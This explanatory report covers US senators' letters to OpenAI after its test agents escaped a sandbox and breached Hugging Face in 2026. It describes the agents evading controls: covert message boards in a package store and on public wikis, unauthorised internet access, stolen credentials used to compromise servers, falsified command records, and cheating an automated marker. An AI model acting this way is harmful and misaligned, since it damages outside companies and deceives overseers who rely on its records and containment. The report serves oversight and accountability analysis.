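# Senators' letters to OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, September 2026

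## The breach, and what was known when the senators wrote

On 9 and 10 September 2026, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Chris Van Hollen, both Democrats, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wrote separately to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Hawley opened a subcommittee investigation with his letter.

The senators wrote in response to a breach in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a New York startup whose online platform hosts open-source AI models and datasets. By the time the senators wrote, OpenAI and a group of outside researchers had each published an account of the breach. A second outside group had then found OpenAI's agents operating on a public website, an incident OpenAI had not disclosed.

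### Agents, evaluations and safeguards

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after it answers, an agent can run a command, read the output, decide what to try next, and continue this way for a very long time. A developer can also start thousands of agents from a single model, each with its own task.

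An evaluation tests what a model can do, often with a long list of tasks that a program marks automatically. The important one here is ExploitGym, whose 898 tasks measure whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. The agent works inside a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer meant to keep it from reaching the developer's other systems or the internet.

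Safeguards are the protections a developer puts around a model. OpenAI's public products have filters that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions that tell the model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky commands before they run. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without these safeguards. If a filter keeps stopping a model, the score doesn't show the model's full ability. OpenAI explained in its technical report on the breach that it wanted to know the most its models could do so that it could decide which protections a release would need.

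That is a fair reason for switching off the filters, though safety then depends mostly on the sandbox. But OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, and did not run them on these evaluations. The same reason does not justify that omission, because a monitor that only reads would not have lowered any score.

### From the first note to the disclosure

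Nearly everything known about the weeks before the breach comes from OpenAI. According to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post of 26 August that summarises the technical report, the trouble began in training. On 12 May an agent could not reach a file it needed, so it left a note asking other agents for the file in an internal store of software packages that many agents shared. The technical report dates the first stray file in that store to 20 April, but the 12 May note is the first entry addressed to other agents. The next day other agents began finding such notes and adding their own, and the store became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart.

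On 26 May agents used the store to reach the open internet without authorisation. At about the same time a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and saw instances of forbidden internet access. Little seems to have resulted from these observations.

A month later, on 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the package store. A security tool raised an alarm on 27 June. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the store as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop the run, so it continued. Late on 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the store offline, and on 5 July a second alarm led staff to discover an administrator-level compromise. This time they took the store down, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement store, which also wiped the message board.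 They resumed the hacking evaluations on 7 July.

The repair held for about a day. By 8 July agents had found a new way onto the internet and set up another message board. From there the breach itself went quickly:

- On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials lying exposed in a public dataset, and posted them to the board for others to use.
- On 11 July agents combined exposed credentials with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's software, and ran their own commands on its servers.
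- On 12 July they reached administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters, less than 13 hours after they had first run code on a single server process.

By 13 July the agents had run code on 41 of the worker machines that serve Hugging Face's datasets, obtained limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories. They had also collected credentials for the company's cloud accounts and its internal messaging platform. OpenAI says two of its models were among the intruders. An internal research model, which OpenAI never intended to release, carried out most of the intrusion, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public, carried out some of it with its safeguards reduced.

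Hugging Face made the first public statement on 16 July, announcing that an outsider had got into its production systems and that it suspected an autonomous AI agent. Casar (2026), a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, recounted the announcement in a letter to Altman on 10 August. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, asking whether the intruder had touched OpenAI's data. At that point, OpenAI's own agents were still loose and had moved on to its research network.

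On 19 July, an alert about that second intrusion set off the investigation. OpenAI did not at first connect it with Hugging Face. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were breached. OpenAI publicly disclosed the incident on 21 July, ten days after its agents had first run commands on Hugging Face's servers.

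### What came out in August

OpenAI's first disclosure gave few details. NPR's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that the company named two of its most capable models as responsible and said it was still investigating. Fortune (2026) reported on 24 July that OpenAI had promised a technical report without giving a date, and that its president, Greg Brockman, had avoided reporters' questions. Casar's letter of 10 August shows how little information Congress had. It describes the intruder as "an AI agent", in the singular, that had spent more than four days loose on the internet.

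The letter also drew on two other disclosures. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unsanctioned actions involving real outside accounts during the institute's hacking tests. Irregular, a firm that evaluates models for OpenAI, had identified a separate case in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access to it. There was therefore already some reason to doubt that the Hugging Face breach was a one-off.

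OpenAI's report and the independent audit both appeared on 26 August. The auditors were two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices on terms set by OpenAI, which Blumenthal later questioned.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched were on the unsanctioned message board. Between 8 and 13 July, those agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

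The agents also organised some of their work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, around a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that received them often delegated work in turn. METR also found that about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained falsified records, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the falsifications METR noticed were small tests by agents working on ways to cheat an automated marker, and METR saw no case in which their stated aim was to fool a human.

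The figure of 1,200 looks reliable. OpenAI searched its logs for transcripts that mentioned the board and handed over 1,196 of them. The auditors traced a random sample of messages back to their authors and concluded that the set covered well over 95% of the relevant activity. The figure of 700 is less certain because it depends on judgments about what each agent was doing. There was far too much text for three people to read, so the auditors left much of the judging to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. METR caught these agents making errors, expects that it missed others, and says it could not rule out that the model had misled the auditors.

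The audit also does not verify OpenAI's chronology. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its claims was outside the audit's scope. The auditors worked from data that OpenAI supplied, nearly all of it dated 7 July or later. OpenAI is the only source for the notes in May, the sighting later that month and the alarm of 27 June.

The most awkward facts for OpenAI are in its own report of 26 August. On 10 August, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) had written, based on what the company was then saying, that OpenAI staff failed to notice the agents' collusion for weeks. The report is worse for OpenAI because it shows that people at the company noticed in late May and again on 27 June, and the testing continued.

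OpenAI says the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent" on 5 July to the leaders in charge of detection and response. Yet the same report says the company's responders identified the board eight days earlier, on 27 June. These statements can both be true if the finding never reached those leaders, and OpenAI concedes that it escalated early warnings poorly. The blog post's sixteen-step timeline has no entry for 27 June, so people who read only the post might miss the discrepancy.

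Casar (2026) wrote to Altman again on 2 September, pointing out that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July and that evaluations had continued each time. This is accurate for the first date but a little unfair for the second, when OpenAI paused for about two days to make repairs. However, OpenAI did not work out why hundreds of supposedly separate agents had been communicating with each other. Fortune (2026), in a 1 September article on the reaction to the two reports, said one of the main complaints was that OpenAI had not shut the evaluation down once it knew about the board.

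OpenAI attributes the breach to agents that got stuck on ExploitGym tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those 198 may have no solution. They accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. The research model was also unusually persistent, and OpenAI had given some of its agents far more room to reason than its public products allow. OpenAI says training made the problem worse. It reviewed a training run that fed into the research model and found that complex cheating and the serious kinds of unauthorised communication had both become more common as the run went on, and that some of the cheating had earned rewards.

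The missing safeguards are the other part of the explanation. In a test that OpenAI built afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the software and standing instructions of the public ChatGPT. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That may be right, but the claim is about the monitoring in place in late August, by which time OpenAI had been improving its review methods with knowledge of the incident.

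OpenAI called the breach a "warning shot" for itself and for the world. It had paused some training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, was still on hold. The company now required monitoring of tests and training runs in which its stronger models used tools. For the most severe alerts, staff had to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false.

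### The days before the letters

On 3 September OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, a new model that it admitted was harder to monitor. The model became the subject of Van Hollen's letter. The same day, The New York Times published a report on the breach, which Blumenthal (2026) relied on to accuse OpenAI of dictating the terms of the independent audit and limiting the data to a single week.

On 4 September, Seetharaman and Satter reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, that agents had taken over DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit, and turned it into another message board. The information did not come from OpenAI. A small group of researchers discovered the takeover while searching the open web for signs of unauthorised agents. The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs an AI safety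 nonprofit called Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former quantitative trader.

The activity they found dates back to the same weeks as the first message board inside OpenAI. Willison (2026) gives the dates in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*. Agents made test edits on another wiki on 11 May and began posting to DseWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the mess and cleaned it up. From 16 June the agents made about 13,000 edits in a week. When the agents worked out that the moderator was deleting pages alphabetically, they started making backup copies with names beginning with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst at the start of July.

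Published totals differ. Reuters reported more than 15,000 edits. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages under 3,700 different names. Blumenthal wrote of "nearly 20,000 posts" on an abandoned website, which appears to be the Ars Technica figure rounded up. "Abandoned" is also not quite accurate, because the site had a moderator.

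OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own when it acknowledged what it called the "wiki incident". Before that, about half the accounts had been found to have names that alluded to the company, such as "OpenAIResearcher", though anyone could have chosen them. The researchers had better evidence in the server logs, which showed that much of the traffic came from Microsoft cloud infrastructure that OpenAI sometimes uses, and that OpenAI employees visited repeatedly after the episode.

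It is less clear what the agents were supposed to be doing. Ars Technica said it was probably a test of hacking ability. Willison thought it was some kind of timed web research exercise, in which the agents left each other answers to save time. His reading fits the pages better, since the name of one refers to construction wages. The difference matters because much of OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face breach depends on the peculiarities of a hacking test. Lukasz Olejnik, a research fellow at King's College London, told Reuters the find suggested that rogue behaviour might not be confined to such tests.

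Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the episode weeks earlier and kept it quiet while executives dealt with the Hugging Face breach. The researchers think OpenAI knew sooner. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visitors connected with OpenAI came to the site, and the researchers infer that employees had seen the posts and shut the agents down. If they are right, OpenAI knew in June. This is plausible but still an inference, and OpenAI's public statement gave no date.

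OpenAI denied that its lawyers had discouraged an investigation. It also said that the wiki activity was unrelated to Hugging Face and would not have belonged in a report on that breach. OpenAI argued more broadly, as quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, that the industry has no clear standard for reporting such misbehaviour, and it promised its own disclosure framework within weeks. Nolan noted that no US statute obliged OpenAI to disclose such incidents, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious ones. The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had received a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

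Researchers were still finding more sites as the senators wrote. On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that independent researchers had identified several more where agents, apparently OpenAI's, had posted messages and shared data. A day later volunteers claimed likely agent activity on at least 14 sites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds were a handful of posts, much of the material had not been independently confirmed, and the volunteers could not yet link most of the sites to any company. Blumenthal also mentioned the additional sites, citing a thread on the forum Hacker News, but OpenAI had acknowledged only the German site.

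## Who wrote to OpenAI, and in what sense the letters were bipartisan

The three senators wrote about different aspects of OpenAI's conduct and set three different deadlines.

| Senator | Party and state | Date of letter | Capacity | Main subject | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | Democrat, Connecticut | Wednesday 9 September | Individual senator | Undisclosed incidents and limits on the independent audit | 24 September |
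| Josh Hawley | Republican, Missouri | Wednesday 9 September | Chair of the Senate Homeland Security subcommittee on disaster management | OpenAI's handling of the breach | 1 October |
| Chris Van Hollen | Democrat, Maryland | Thursday 10 September | Individual senator, as far as reports show | Whether GPT-6 Astra can be monitored, and federal access to information about it | 17 September (reported) |

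No other Senate letter to OpenAI about the breach has surfaced from the week of 8 to 14 September.

Senator Richard Blumenthal signed his letter without a committee title. Nothing in the coverage of Van Hollen's letter suggests that he wrote for a committee either. Both senators sent letters of inquiry, which request answers or records that the recipient has no legal duty to provide. Hawley wrote as a chair, and his investigation can use powers granted by the Senate.

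Van Hollen gave OpenAI a week to reply, Blumenthal 15 days and Hawley 22. Hawley also seems to have asked for the most, so his deadline was not necessarily the most lenient. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which broke the news of his investigation, he sent 16 questions and asked for a wide array of documents. Blumenthal sent seven questions.

Van Hollen's deadline is the least certain entry in the table. It comes from a report by Jiemian News, a Chinese outlet, which the web portal Sina carried on 11 September. Van Hollen's press release of 29 September, distributed by Targeted News Service, confirms that he wrote to OpenAI and called on it to reevaluate the release of GPT-6 Astra.

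### Conflicting accounts of who wrote and when

Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) dates Hawley's letter to 9 September. Van Hollen made his demands the next day, Thursday 10 September. The Associated Press story that ABC News ran as *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) gives Thursday for both senators, which is a day late for Hawley. Most outlets reported his investigation that Thursday.

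Kapko's CyberScoop article, *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (2026), says Hawley wrote on Tuesday, which would have been 8 September. That is almost certainly a slip, because the copy of the letter that CyberScoop attached has 9 September in its title.

The AP story also leaves out Blumenthal, though his letter was public. MLex published *US Senator Blumenthal questions OpenAI about Hugging Face hack* (2026) at 19:00 GMT on 9 September, mid-afternoon in Washington. Someone who read only the AP story would think that one Republican and one Democrat had written to OpenAI, but the senators who wrote were two Democrats and one Republican.

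Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* attributes Wednesday's letters to "members" of one Homeland Security subcommittee, which makes it sound as if the panel acted together. Hawley and Blumenthal were the two senators who wrote that day, and only Hawley wrote on the subcommittee's behalf. If Blumenthal also had a seat on it, he did not cite that seat.

### What "bipartisan" can mean

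Strictly, a letter is bipartisan when members of both parties sign it. People also use the word when a Republican and a Democrat write separately about the same event, whether they ask for the same thing or for different things.

A joint letter from senators of both parties requires much more agreement than separate letters about the same event. The two offices have to settle on every line, and the company that receives the letter knows that both parties want those particular answers. Senators who write separately don't have to agree on what to ask, and the company can answer one of them fully and the other in less detail.

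None of the September letters was bipartisan in the strict sense. Blumenthal signed his alone, and reports name no co-signers for Hawley's letter or Van Hollen's.

The senators' requests partly overlapped. Hawley, a Republican, and Blumenthal, a Democrat, both objected to how little the outside auditors had been able to see, and both wanted to know about incidents other than the Hugging Face breach. They could plausibly have written a joint letter on those two points.

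The letters from the two Democrats, Blumenthal and Van Hollen, were the most alike. Both challenged OpenAI for releasing GPT-6 Astra even though the company considered the model harder to monitor, and both asked about other incidents. Reports of Hawley's letter describe questions about the breach and OpenAI's internal policies, but do not mention Astra.

Each senator also had concerns of his own. Van Hollen wanted OpenAI to give technical information to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. According to Jiemian News, he also said that OpenAI should immediately stop offering its models to the public if it could not show that they can be monitored well enough to be safe. Hawley asked who would be liable when an AI system goes rogue.

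The letters were clearly bipartisan in the loosest sense. All three senators wrote because of the breach or cited it, although Van Hollen used it mainly as a reason to worry about a newer model. The AP's headline, "Senators from both parties question OpenAI", is accurate, but it does not mean that the senators had agreed on anything, and the story properly calls their queries "separate".

Hawley and Blumenthal wrote separately on the same day, although they had already worked together on AI. In his letter, Blumenthal promoted the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits. He and Hawley had introduced that bill together in September 2025.

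### The earlier letters

Two House members had already signed a joint letter to Altman about the breach. Andy Ogles, a Tennessee Republican, and Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, sent it on 31 July on behalf of the House Homeland Security Committee. Ogles chairs the committee's subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection, and Ramirez is its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. They announced the letter on 3 August in *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

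OpenAI had disclosed the breach only ten days earlier, and on 28 July it had added that its models had also compromised accounts on other companies' platforms while trying to get into Hugging Face. Ogles and Ramirez were concerned that the models had overcome OpenAI's controls and that OpenAI had apparently failed to notice in real time.

They also raised a less discussed problem with the guardrails on AI models, which can fail to stop misuse and can also keep people defending a network from using the models to investigate an attack.

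Ogles and Ramirez asked only for a briefing as soon as possible. They sent no list of questions, demanded no documents and set no date. Their tone was mild: "Safety, security, and innovation must coexist."

A set of letters from December 2025 suggests that this doesn't have to happen when both parties sign, even if each side strikes out whatever the other dislikes. Hawley and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, jointly wrote to AI companies, including Anthropic and Google, about scammers' use of their products. Hassan signed as ranking member of the Joint Economic Committee (2025), and Hawley signed simply as a senator.

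Their letter to Anthropic runs to nine pages and 16 numbered requests, many of them in several parts. They asked how many people Anthropic employed to prevent scams, how many accounts it had closed for fraud, and how often human reviewers had checked those decisions. They set a deadline of 14 January 2026.

Hawley's letter with Hassan, a Democrat, shows that he was willing to sign a joint letter and that such a letter can be detailed and demanding. But their subject was fraud, which is easier to agree on because nearly everyone in both parties opposes it. They also wrote that they hoped to work productively with the company, whereas in September 2026 Hawley was accusing OpenAI of recklessness. He may also have preferred to open an investigation in his own name, though he has given no public reason for writing alone.

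Most of the members of Congress who wrote about the breach in August were Democrats writing without Republicans. Rozen (2026) reported in *US House Democrats press Anthropic, OpenAI about rogue AI agents* that 29 House members, led by Casar and Doris Matsui, signed the 10 August letter to OpenAI. Another letter, with 22 signers, went to Anthropic, whose agents had broken into three companies' systems during tests.

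The House Democrats asked OpenAI how it monitored agents during testing and whether the agents had evaded its controls. They cited a Reuters report that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests, and said Congress should hold hearings. They also complained that OpenAI had not released the relevant logs (Representative Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). OpenAI replied, but on 2 September, a week before Blumenthal and Hawley wrote, Casar (2026) called its answer insufficient.

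These letters had far more signatures than the one from Ogles and Ramirez and asked for more, but only Democrats signed them. The Ogles and Ramirez letter may well have mattered more to OpenAI. Republicans controlled the House, so Ogles, a Republican subcommittee chair, was in a better position to arrange a hearing than 29 Democrats.

Five Democratic senators had also written on 3 August, but to the Trump administration rather than OpenAI. Kirsten Gillibrand (2026), Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Christopher Coons and Mark Kelly addressed six senior officials, including the secretaries of state, the Treasury and commerce. They called the breach a "dramatic example" of the risks and said the federal government could not be passive.

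Their main complaint, however, was how the administration restricted access to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to two of its models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone. The senators sent nine requests about the rules and legal authority behind such decisions and asked for a response within 30 days. They feared that unpredictable restrictions would push customers towards Chinese models.

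These Democrats agreed with Ogles and Ramirez on one point, noting that Hugging Face had turned to a Chinese model to investigate the breach because American models refused too much of the work. There was therefore some agreement across party lines in the summer that safeguards can be too restrictive, but the senators who wrote in September were worried that safeguards were too weak.

### Whether Hawley made the pressure bipartisan

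Hawley opened his investigation amid a bipartisan backlash that had already begun, as the Washington Examiner reports in *Josh Hawley opens investigation into OpenAI agents hacking Hugging Face*. The "now" in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*, could easily give the impression that Republicans only joined in when Hawley sent his letter, though the article does not claim this.

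The claim is wrong for Congress as a whole, because Ogles signed his letter with Ramirez 40 days before Hawley wrote. By early August, a group of Republican state attorneys general had also told Altman to preserve records about the breach, according to Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*. One of them, Brenna Bird of Iowa, wrote that OpenAI's failure to make its products safe posed "an imminent risk of substantial harm to our States".

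Hawley, too, had dealt with OpenAI before. In September 2025, after parents testified at a hearing about children who had died by suicide, he demanded documents from OpenAI and four other companies about their chatbot policies. He did so as chair of a different subcommittee, on crime and counterterrorism (Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*, 2025).

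The claim of bipartisanship is much more defensible if limited to the Senate. The senators who had spoken up about rogue agents in August were Gillibrand's group of Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent who generally votes with the Democrats. Sanders had asked Altman and two other chief executives to pause developing new models. Hawley is the only Republican senator known to have written to OpenAI about the breach.

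Hawley went further than Ogles, who had asked for a briefing and spoken of working with industry. Hawley called it "reckless" that OpenAI had not acted more drastically once its staff knew what the agents were doing, and he opened an investigation.

Still, Ogles and Hawley are only two Republicans, and their views are little evidence of what the rest of their party thinks. On 7 August President Trump complained that members of Congress wanted to regulate the AI industry "out of business". Hawley's investigation did not directly contradict the president, because a senator can demand answers from a company without supporting new rules for it.

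Congress has a poor record of turning bipartisan concern about technology companies into law. The AP story on ABC News noted that members of both parties say they want more guardrails on these companies, yet even narrow bills have failed. In 2024 a bipartisan Senate working group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, but Congress has since done little to carry out the recommendation.

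## Blumenthal's letter: undisclosed incidents and the independence of the audit

Blumenthal wrote to Altman "with serious alarm" about evidence that OpenAI's agents had broken more rules, in more places, than the company had admitted. He also accused OpenAI of restricting the outside audit and of releasing a new model that would make the next audit harder. METR's report had already answered part of what he asked, and he seems to have misread it on one point. But only OpenAI could answer most of his seven questions.

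### The seven questions

Blumenthal first asked for a list and description of every incident in which OpenAI's agents had escaped containment and done something unauthorised. He was responding to an OpenAI employee's remark, reported by Time magazine, that the breach looked like a big warning shot to outsiders, but that inside the company "related incidents have been happening for a while".

OpenAI's technical report already describes several incidents that could belong on the list. On 8 May an agent that couldn't open some Google Drive links tried and failed to reach the internet through the package store. On 13 May another agent used someone's exposed Hugging Face credential to look for a missing file. On 26 May, about six weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, agents found six exposed credentials belonging to other people. They used them to create a repository on Hugging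 Face and run a web proxy there, which relayed their traffic to other sites. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this activity was connected to the July breach.

In August, Casar (2026) asked OpenAI how often its models had got onto the internet without permission. He complained that the reply mentioned "earlier training and evaluation activities" in a footnote without describing or counting them. A full answer to Blumenthal would give the date of each incident, the model, the limit it broke, any outsiders affected and when staff first noticed. OpenAI could still read his request narrowly, because an agent allowed to use the web can misuse it without escaping anything. Fortune reported that researchers believed the agents on the newly discovered websites had that permission.

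Blumenthal's next request, which would cover those agents, was for a list of all the websites and other channels that agents had used to coordinate. He also asked OpenAI to explain how it had missed nearly 20,000 posts over several weeks. The German wiki was the main reason for the request, but more sites were turning up. TechSpot reported that they included university link shorteners and the personal sites of Polish tech workers. A complete list would also have to include channels other than public websites, because METR found that some agents in the July breach had passed files to each other through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face.

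OpenAI has partly explained why it missed so much, saying in its technical report that its chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on staff who used models for coding, rather than on research runs. A full explanation would also cover whether anyone checked what agents with web access were sending out, as well as what they were reading. The agents that created the Hugging Face repository on 26 May used a service that OpenAI had set up to give them controlled access to internet content.

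On the audit, Blumenthal asked whether OpenAI had withheld anything from METR and Redwood, why it had supplied data for such a short period, and whether that data covered the German site. He also asked whether the auditors had unrestricted access to the prompt and orchestration logs, which record the instructions agents receive and how the system launches and manages those agents. The New York Times report on the audit's limits prompted these questions. To answer them fully, OpenAI would have to list everything the auditors requested but did not get and explain why.

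He then asked about GPT-6 Astra, and how OpenAI had assessed whether "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" would affect oversight and record-keeping. Both terms describe ways for a model to do more of its reasoning in internal numerical states, without writing it down. Researchers had warned that this could make it harder to repeat an investigation like METR's, which relied on agents' written reasoning to explain why they joined the attack. OpenAI could answer with test results, for example by showing its monitors records of known misbehaviour by Astra and by GPT-5.6 Sol, and reporting how often they detected each model's misbehaviour.

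Blumenthal also asked why OpenAI had released Astra at all, weeks after the breach, when it knew the model was better at evading monitoring. The question is awkward for OpenAI because, in response to the breach, it now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever models of Astra's class use tools. It was therefore relying more on written reasoning just as it released a model whose written reasoning was harder to monitor. To give a useful answer, OpenAI would need to say who approved the release, what convinced them that monitoring still worked well enough, and what result would have stopped them.

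Blumenthal next raised the researchers' inference that OpenAI had known about the German wiki by June. He asked when the company learned that agents might be using other sites, and why it did not disclose this. Willison also presumes that OpenAI shut the agents down on 22 June. If so, OpenAI had seen agents communicating in secret five days before its security staff found the message board in the package store. OpenAI's defence that the wiki was a separate matter explains why its breach report left the wiki out, but not why the company published nothing about it elsewhere.

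Finally, Blumenthal asked when the Safety and Security Committee, which advises OpenAI's board on critical safety decisions, heard about the breaches and what it did. OpenAI says the committee provides independent oversight at board level and that the investigation went through its established safety governance, but gives no dates. The dates would show whether directors knew about the warning signs in May and June or found out only after the damage.

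He also asked for any of the committee's recommendations that OpenAI had rejected or not carried out. This request extends beyond the breach, which arguably makes it the most intrusive in the letter. OpenAI had no legal duty to reply, so it was unlikely to hand over a list of the safety advice it had turned down.

### Who controlled the audit

Outside auditors can be honest and competent without being independent. Their independence also depends on who decides what they examine, who holds the evidence and who can stop them publishing. A company that controls all of this can keep auditors away from whatever would embarrass it most and still truthfully say that outsiders have examined it.

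METR reports that OpenAI set the period for the METR and Redwood audit as 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI said it chose 26 June because agents first gained administrator access to the package store that day, and 13 July because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The dates are sensible for a study of the attack, but they exclude the message board in May, the sighting by OpenAI staff later that month, and the agents' attack on OpenAI's own research network between 13 and 19 July.

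OpenAI had less control over the questions. METR had recently published its own list of what an independent investigation should cover, and on 29 July it agreed on seven questions with OpenAI. Six closely match questions on METR's list. OpenAI asked for the other, whether the nature of ExploitGym had contributed to the agents' misbehaviour. That was worth asking, though the answer could shift some of the blame from OpenAI's models to the test.

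The agreement left out some of the harder questions on METR's list: whether the breach was part of a pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its own investigation. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and thought a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

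OpenAI held all the evidence, so the auditors had to request data and wait for it. They could not search OpenAI's systems or run the research model that did most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had locked that model away from its own researchers too. The auditors began with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 message board entries. During the same visit, OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts and, late on the final day, the full set of 1.2 million entries.

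On 3 August the auditors proposed a much more complete set of data. They said they could also proceed with what they had, as long as they described the gaps. OpenAI chose to proceed with the existing data, saying the full set would take substantial time to put together.

The auditors then tested how much they were missing by trying to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the auditors could find the author of only three of those. OpenAI repeated the analysis with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It invited the auditors back for a third visit and gave them a much fuller set of transcripts, which they used for their final figures.

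OpenAI deserves credit for checking the auditors' finding and then supplying better data. But if the auditors had stopped after the two days originally planned, they would have based their conclusions on a minority of the activity, chosen by OpenAI. They learned only on their third visit that agents had falsified some records of their own commands.

OpenAI also had considerable power over what the auditors published. They could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other nonpublic information. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although their private report contained more than 100. It also removed some details of how it had trained and used the research model.

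METR changed some of the report's emphasis and tone in response to several rounds of comments from OpenAI. It admits that it considered that other AI companies might not invite investigators in if the experience looked too unpleasant, and that this influenced some judgment calls in the drafting. METR says it stands by its conclusions.

The auditors had one useful protection, a statement at the top of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. If OpenAI had insisted on hiding something important, the auditors could have used this statement to warn readers. They had more freedom than METR (2025), which needed OpenAI's approval under a nondisclosure agreement before it could publish its review of the safety testing of gpt-oss-120b, an earlier OpenAI model.

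METR took no payment for the audit of the breach, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models to analyse the transcripts. METR estimated that this use was worth about $400,000.

### Whether OpenAI "dictated the terms"

Blumenthal was nearly right that the auditors received data on only a single week. Almost all their transcripts dated from 7 to 13 July, but OpenAI had set an 18-day period and, at the auditors' request, gave them one transcript from 26 June. The auditors may have caused some of the confusion, because the summary that METR and Redwood posted online gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI had defined.

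OpenAI set the most important limits on the audit, and the auditors negotiated within them. "Dictated" is a fair word for the dates and for OpenAI's right to remove information, but it is too strong for the questions, most of which came from METR's own list. It also leaves out how much OpenAI's cooperation improved during August.

OpenAI calls the work an "independent investigation" of the alignment issues in the breach, and a spokesperson told Reuters that the company had acted in good faith by working with outside experts. METR largely supports this account, describing OpenAI as "very forthcoming" and the exercise as a strong precedent. But METR also says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, so its praise deserves slightly less weight. Casar criticized the arrangement as "hand-picked investigators" with "six days of supervised access". Hawley also objected to the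 limits.

The audit seems reasonably independent on the narrower question of what the agents did during the attack. The auditors found gaps in their data, got OpenAI to fill most of them and published unflattering findings. There was no independent audit of OpenAI's own conduct, because the agreement excluded the subject. Blumenthal was right to press the company on this.

METR's report also answers some of Blumenthal's questions. The auditors had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they did not have unrestricted access to its logs. OpenAI agreed on 14 August to provide "most" but not all of the data in the auditors' final proposal. Neither of the two main datasets covered the German site.

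### Claims that went further than their sources

Blumenthal's claim that the agents planned to "sacrifice" themselves as decoys to protect the wider effort is probably wrong. He cited the part of METR's report on tripwires, but METR and Redwood's summary gives a different reason for the sacrifices. Agents had set up tripwires that would send information to the message board about how the automated marker worked. To set these off, they recruited "sacrificial" agents to end their runs early and submit their work. Those agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the others could learn about the marker.

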